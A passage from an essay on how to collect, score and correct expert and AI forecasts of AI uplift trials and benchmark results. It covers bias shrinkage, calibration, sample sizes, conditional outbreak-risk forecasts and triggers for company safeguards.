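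When successes are rare, researchers should ask forecasters for counts, such as how many of 77 people will finish. Thinking in whole people may help forecasters see how much the result depends on chance.

Active Site also wanted forecasters to record in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly suggested asking researchers and decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent the real danger.

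### Benchmark runs

Benchmark questions need exact wording too. For example, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), which asked about a chatbot leaderboard, specified the column to be used, the time of day when the organisers would read it and two tie-breaks. It also gave the current leader's score. A question about a capability measurement should also fix the benchmark's version, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget, since each can change the score.

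A capability evaluation has no control arm, so the second step of the procedure has to change. Forecasters could instead predict the model's score with and without tools, or with one attempt and with ten. The baselines would be the latest score and a continuation of the trend, with the models and dates used to calculate the trend fixed beforehand.

Time is the main difficulty. Barker and colleagues' survey stayed open for about six weeks, but a company may test and release a new model in less time. A small standing panel could agree to answer within two days, using a template in which only the model and the benchmark change. If the model is still secret, the panel could forecast the score of the company's next release, whatever it is. Employees who have watched the model train can also take part, but researchers should report these forecasts separately because the employees may already have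 seen similar scores.

### Objections

Forecasts could influence the trial if participants hear about them. Staff who learn that experts expect a 40% saving may try harder with the AI, or may become discouraged when it doesn't help. In their meta-analysis, Evans and colleagues included only studies where collecting forecasts could not affect the outcome, and they note that there is little evidence about the effects of collecting forecasts. Researchers can reduce the risk by inviting forecasters privately, excluding participants' managers and publishing nothing until the trial ends.

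McKenzie and Miguel see value in asking the participants themselves for forecasts, because people's effort depends on what they expect to gain. Being asked may change how participants behave, so researchers could ask a random half of each arm and compare the two halves to check for an effect.

Evans and colleagues also warn that people who commission forecasts may have strategic motives. Researchers may want a result to look surprising, and they can make it look that way without faking anything. They could ask about ten outcomes and report the two that forecasters got most wrong, leave a failed pilot out of the study description, or use a wide slider to raise the forecasts before announcing a small effect. Requiring teams to collect a forecast of the registered main outcome and publish every answer would prevent the selective reporting. Someone outside the team should check the description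 and the answer format. These steps don't help if teams collect forecasts only when they expect a surprise, so funders would need to require forecasts for all the AI trials they support.

Forecasters' time is scarce, but paying them costs little. Members of the platform's panel who complete a year earn $550 on average for about 30 to 50 surveys, or $11 to $18 per survey. Thirty such forecasters would cost roughly $330 to $550 per study, while Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million.

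Specialists are harder to find, and the same few virologists or security researchers could soon get forecast requests for every new trial. The platform lists only 442 active forecasters across all subjects. To limit the burden, teams can ask specialists only about the main outcome and the two arms, and leave the secondary questions to the panel and AI models. A team with many possible questions could reserve the specialists for those where the AI models give the widest ranges, since the models' errors tend to be largest there.

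## What scored forecasts can teach and how they can guide decisions

Researchers who have scored someone's forecasts on several studies can use that record to correct the person's next forecast. They can also widen a forecaster's ranges if earlier ones were too narrow, and give more weight to people who have done well. All of this takes more studies than anyone has yet collected on AI.

### Correcting one person's forecasts

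A person's average error over a few questions is partly luck. A better estimate of their lasting bias lies between their own average error, *d*, and the average error of all forecasters, *g*:

estimated bias = *g* + *w*(*d* − *g*), where *w* = *v* / (*v* + *s*²/*n*)

Here *v* is the variance across people in their lasting biases, *s*² is the variance of one person's errors across questions, and *n* is the number of independent questions.

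Suppose forecasters overestimate the time AI saves by 10 percentage points on average. Individual forecasters' lasting biases vary around that average with an SD of 5 points, and each person's errors vary around their own bias with an SD of 10. One forecaster has been 20 points too high on average. If that record covers two independent questions, the weight on it, *w*, is a third, and the estimated bias is 13 points. If it covers 18 questions, *w* is 0.82 and the estimated bias is 18 points. When this forecaster next predicts a saving of 40%, the corrected forecast is 27% with the short record and 22% with the long one.

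Correcting ranges is harder, because low coverage can have two causes. If only 60% of results fall inside someone's 80% ranges, the ranges may be about two thirds as wide as they should be. Ranges of the right width would also contain 60% of results if they were all too high by one standard deviation of the forecaster's errors. An analyst should therefore correct any consistent bias first and widen the ranges only if coverage is still too low.

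A single question gives little evidence of how well calibrated forecasters are. Participants in the AI Digest survey could add 80% ranges to their forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reports that 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did. The participants would look slightly too cautious if judged only on the software benchmark and overconfident if judged only on revenue. The average over all seven questions was 77%, close to the ideal of 80%.

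### How many studies it takes

Questions about the same study share errors. Someone who overestimates how many novices will grow cells will probably overestimate how many assemble DNA. If *k* studies have *m* questions each, and a forecaster's errors on two questions from the same study have a correlation of *ρ*, the questions are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For ten studies of 12 questions with a correlation of 0.5, that is 120/6.5, or about 18. Asking a hundred questions per study would barely help, since the total can never exceed 20. Forty studies with three questions each also make 120 questions, but these are worth 60.

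Even this estimate is too high if errors are also correlated between studies, as they would be if a forecaster misjudges AI in general. If the correlation between errors on questions from different studies is just 0.1, the 120 questions provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

Eighteen independent questions are enough to estimate a forecaster's bias roughly, but not to check reliably whether their ranges are well calibrated. Even perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would typically contain between 62% and 98% of the 18 results.

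Identifying the better of two forecasters also takes a long record. Suppose neither is biased, but one's errors have an SD of 10 points and the other's 12.5. If all these errors are independent, the worse forecaster will have the lower mean squared error 39% of the time after two questions, and still 18% of the time after 18 questions. Event-forecasting contests have the same problem. Wilson reports that Metaculus's professionals beat the team of AI systems by 8.9 points per question in the last quarter of 2024, but even that lead was not statistically significant.

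A fair comparison of people who forecast different studies also has to account for how hard each result was to predict. The Social Science Prediction Platform therefore has a second leaderboard that compares each person with the average forecast on the same questions. This removes much of the effect of difficulty, but it can't reveal a bias that all the forecasters share.

Collecting ten studies would take five years even at two a year, the rate that the laboratory trial's co-author called for in a post for METR, and forecasters' biases may change in that time as AI changes. Smaller studies would be quicker. METR's pilot on a fixed research task needed only eight hours of active work from each participant, though repeating it with the same task would produce highly correlated errors.

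AI models can build a track record faster, but each new model has to start over because only studies released after its cut-off count. With a correlation of 0.5 within papers, GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions from 21 papers provide as much information as at most 42 independent questions. The overall result is still fairly stable. Vivalt found that the mean squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper was left out.

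### What the first AI trials can teach

Two uplift trials with outside forecasts are too few to show reliably how much to correct such forecasts. The economists overestimated AI's benefit in METR's first trial by a factor of 1.95, and the median forecasts for the laboratory trial implied an overestimate by a factor of 2.85. The average is about 2.4, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 26, so forecasters might even typically underestimate AI's benefit almost fivefold.

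Dividing forecasts by 2.4 anyway could make them worse. It would have turned a correct prediction of the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot into a prediction of a slowdown.

These trials are more useful for the facts they provide. The laboratory trial's co-author points out that people used to disagree widely about how much novices could do without AI. Future forecasters can start from the measured rate of 6.6% instead of the 30% that virologists expected.

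The trials are less useful for deciding which forecasters to trust. Parry and colleagues ranked the laboratory trial's forecasters on 12 questions. At a correlation of 0.5 between questions, those 12 provide about as much information as two independent questions, so some of the top 15 forecasters were probably just lucky.

### From trials to long-term risk

A more basic objection is that people who are good at predicting next year's trial may be no better than others at predicting disasters or the world in 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in its 2022 tournament with beliefs about various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

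That result doesn't rule out a modest connection. Luck in the accuracy scores pulls the correlation towards zero. If the true correlation were 0.2 and 40% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the expected measured correlation would be 0.2 × √0.4, or about 0.13, which is below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 participants. Short-term questions also can't separate worried from unworried people if both groups expect the same short-term results.

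Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 may better separate the views of superforecasters and domain experts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts' view by a factor of nine, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to find the most accurate members of its AI panel and see what they believe about other topics.

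Waiting to see whether disasters happen would reveal almost nothing about the accuracy of disaster forecasts. Suppose one person puts the annual risk of a major outbreak at 0.3% and another at 0.18%. The chance of a century without one is 74% on the first estimate and 84% on the second, so even that outcome would hardly favour one estimate over the other. Forecasters' track records on shorter-term questions are weak evidence about such forecasts, but they may be the best evidence that ever becomes available.

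A trial can also inform a risk estimate without measuring general forecasting skill. Someone who worries that novices will use AI to make viruses is relying on a belief about how much AI helps them. If a trial's results contradict that belief, the person has a reason to reconsider the risk, even if their record on other questions is good.

The laboratory trial's forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues report a median estimate of 0.3% for the full sample and 0.18% for the 15 forecasters who were most accurate on the trial. This difference is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% in the full sample and from 0.01% to 0.725% among the top 15.

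The lower median may reflect who was in the top 15 rather than better judgement about the trial. Ten of them were superforecasters, who may give lower probabilities to disasters in general. Comparing accurate superforecasters with inaccurate ones would be a better test, but 30 people and about two independent questions are too few.

### What a result would mean

In a conditional forecast, people predict one thing assuming that another has a stated value. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine the laboratory trial repeated in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the outbreak risk given each of several possible results.

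| Assumed share of novices with models who succeed | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (with 5% succeeding without models) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The estimate rose almost linearly, by about 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of success. Forecasters thought the trial's tasks were more closely linked to making an actual virus than to an outbreak. That seems reasonable, since an outbreak also requires that someone release a pathogen and that it spread.

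The actual result of the 2025 trial changed risk estimates less. The typical forecaster had overestimated the success rate with models about fivefold, but among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median risk estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

A small change is reasonable because the trial used models from 2025, the outbreak question was about 2028, and few participants succeeded in either arm. The forecasters had seen each other's estimates before the second survey, so it is impossible to say how much of the change came from the trial.

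Recording conditional forecasts before a trial helps to separate good reasons for keeping an estimate from excuses. If someone writes that no plausible result would change their estimate, funders may want to know that before they pay for the trial. Someone who writes that a small uplift would halve their estimate, but doesn't lower it when the uplift is small, should explain why.

Recorded answers also make it possible to check whether a person's beliefs fit together. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.3%, sees a 10% chance of the fivefold uplift and would then raise the risk to 0.7%. Their estimate if the uplift doesn't appear should be

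(0.3% − 0.1 × 0.7%) / 0.9 ≈ 0.26%

So the result this person expects should barely lower their estimate, while the unlikely result should more than double it. Someone who plans to lower their estimate to 0.1% after the expected result has either overstated their current estimate or understated the chance of uplift.

### Conditions that never occur

Most conditional forecasts are never scored. If nobody repeats the laboratory trial, or the results differ from those assumed, the forecasts that depended on those results can't be checked. Even if a condition is met, a single year without an outbreak can't show whether 0.3% or 0.7% was the better forecast. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets have to refund traders when a condition fails, which is one reason they have been slow to try conditional questions.

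People may also overstate how much they would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier biosecurity survey, the median expert put epidemic risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching top virologists on a test. AI matched them in April 2025, but a survey later that year about the laboratory trial again found a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of a disaster. The second survey's respondents were different people, many of them superforecasters, and some may have expected safeguards to contain the danger. Researchers would have to survey the original experts again to learn whether they followed their own conditional forecasts.

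AI forecasters can answer any number of conditional questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect AI forecasters to improve gradually and are working on a new test.

A conditional forecast may also fail to answer the question a decision-maker cares about. If a trial found a large uplift, governments might tighten controls, which could lower the risk. A forecaster who expects this could correctly give a low risk for the case where the uplift is large. An official who wants to know the risk without new controls has to say so in the question.

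Researchers can test this distinction in a game. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, which researchers can replay from the same saved position with one change to see what that change caused. Success in a game may not carry over to biology.

Randomized trials partly solve this problem. Forecasting the result for each arm means making two conditional forecasts, one assuming that people have AI and one assuming that they don't. Both conditions occur, so both forecasts can be scored, and random assignment lets us attribute the difference between the arms to the AI. Scores from trials are therefore a good record of how well someone predicts causal effects, at least over a few weeks or months.

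To test forecasts about risks beyond a trial, researchers can add conditional questions that can be answered sooner. They could ask how a company would change its safeguards within six months if a trial found a large uplift, or what the next trial would find. Scoring these forecasts would show whether forecasters understand the steps between a trial and a disaster, even if the disaster never happens.

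### Null results and sample sizes

A researcher says in a testimonial for the Social Science Prediction Platform that recorded forecasts help when people respond to a null result or a small effect with "we never thought that would work". Choosing which outcomes to ask about also led to useful conversations with policymakers, because it can reveal that a programme doesn't match their goals.

A surprising null result must be precise to count as strong evidence against a forecast. If experts expect AI to save 20% of staff time and a trial finds no saving, a standard error of 4 percentage points makes the expected saving very unlikely, but with a standard error of 15 points the experts could easily have been right.

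Researchers can also use corrected forecasts to choose a sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations (SD), a simple trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people per arm. If researchers halve a forecast of 0.4 SD based on past scores, they need about 390 people per arm instead of 98.

Choosing a trial's size from the average forecast alone is a mistake, because the true effect may be smaller. Suppose 0.1 SD and 0.3 SD are equally likely. A trial with 390 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, 0.2 SD, but it has a 29% chance of detecting the smaller effect and a 99% chance of detecting the larger one, which average to 64%. Raising that average to 80% would take about 980 people per arm, so the researchers may prefer to run a small trial first.

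### Choosing which trial to run

Vivalt suggests focusing research on topics where AI forecasts are uncertain and where resolving the uncertainty could change a policy decision. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a forecast and *z* the distance between the expected effect and the smallest effect worth paying for, divided by *σ*. If the forecast follows a normal distribution, the expected benefit of learning the true effect before deciding is

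*σ*[*φ*(*z*) − *z*Φ(−*z*)]

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−*z*) is the area under it below −*z*.

Suppose an AI tutor is worth its price if it raises test scores by at least 0.10 SD. One tutor has an expected effect of 0.12 SD and another 0.30 SD, both with a *σ* of 0.10 SD. Learning the true effect before deciding whether to buy is worth 0.031 SD per pupil for the first tutor and 0.0008 SD for the second. Although the forecasts are equally uncertain, the information is about 36 times as valuable for the first tutor, because the second is almost certainly worth buying anyway. Both values are upper limits on what a real trial is worth, since a trial has sampling error.

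A team that can test several treatments and keep only the best might choose those with the highest 90% quantile instead of the highest average. A treatment with a low expected effect but a small chance of a very large one is worth testing under this rule, since the team can drop it if it fails. In Vivalt's data, the rule would change between 21% and 40% of the forecasts in the top tenth, depending on the model. But Vivalt warns that a high quantile can also result from sampling error. A team that ignored this could favour treatments merely because it planned to test them in small trials.

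### Results that trigger safeguards

The laboratory trial's co-author recommends that AI companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and think about which results should trigger their use. Filters against dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for a trial's results before starting may have to delay a model or release it without the safeguards.

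Conditional forecasts can help set the trigger for stricter safeguards. The survey's medians suggest an outbreak risk of about 0.6% if 20% of novices succeeded with AI, twice as high as if 5% did. Whether that justifies stricter safeguards depends on what they cost and how well they work, which forecasters could also estimate.

The trigger must allow for sampling error. Suppose AI really raises the success rate from 5% to 20%, in a trial as large as Active Site's. The measured increase would have a standard error of about 5 points, so it would fall short of a 15-point trigger half the time. It would reach a 10-point trigger about 83% of the time, and if AI made no difference, that trigger would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

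Companies can use forecasts to start preparing before a trial reaches the trigger. If a panel gives a 20% chance that next year's trial will reach it, a company could start building the safeguards now and decide later whether to use them. The panel could also estimate what the last trial would have found with the newest model. Four frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, so its result was already partly out of date when it became available.

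A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the forecasts and trials for a downloadable model have to come before its release. The co-author also stresses that the laboratory trial covered only one danger, novices doing bench work. A small uplift for novices is weak evidence of how much AI could help a team of experts design something new, and trials with experts will be much harder to run.
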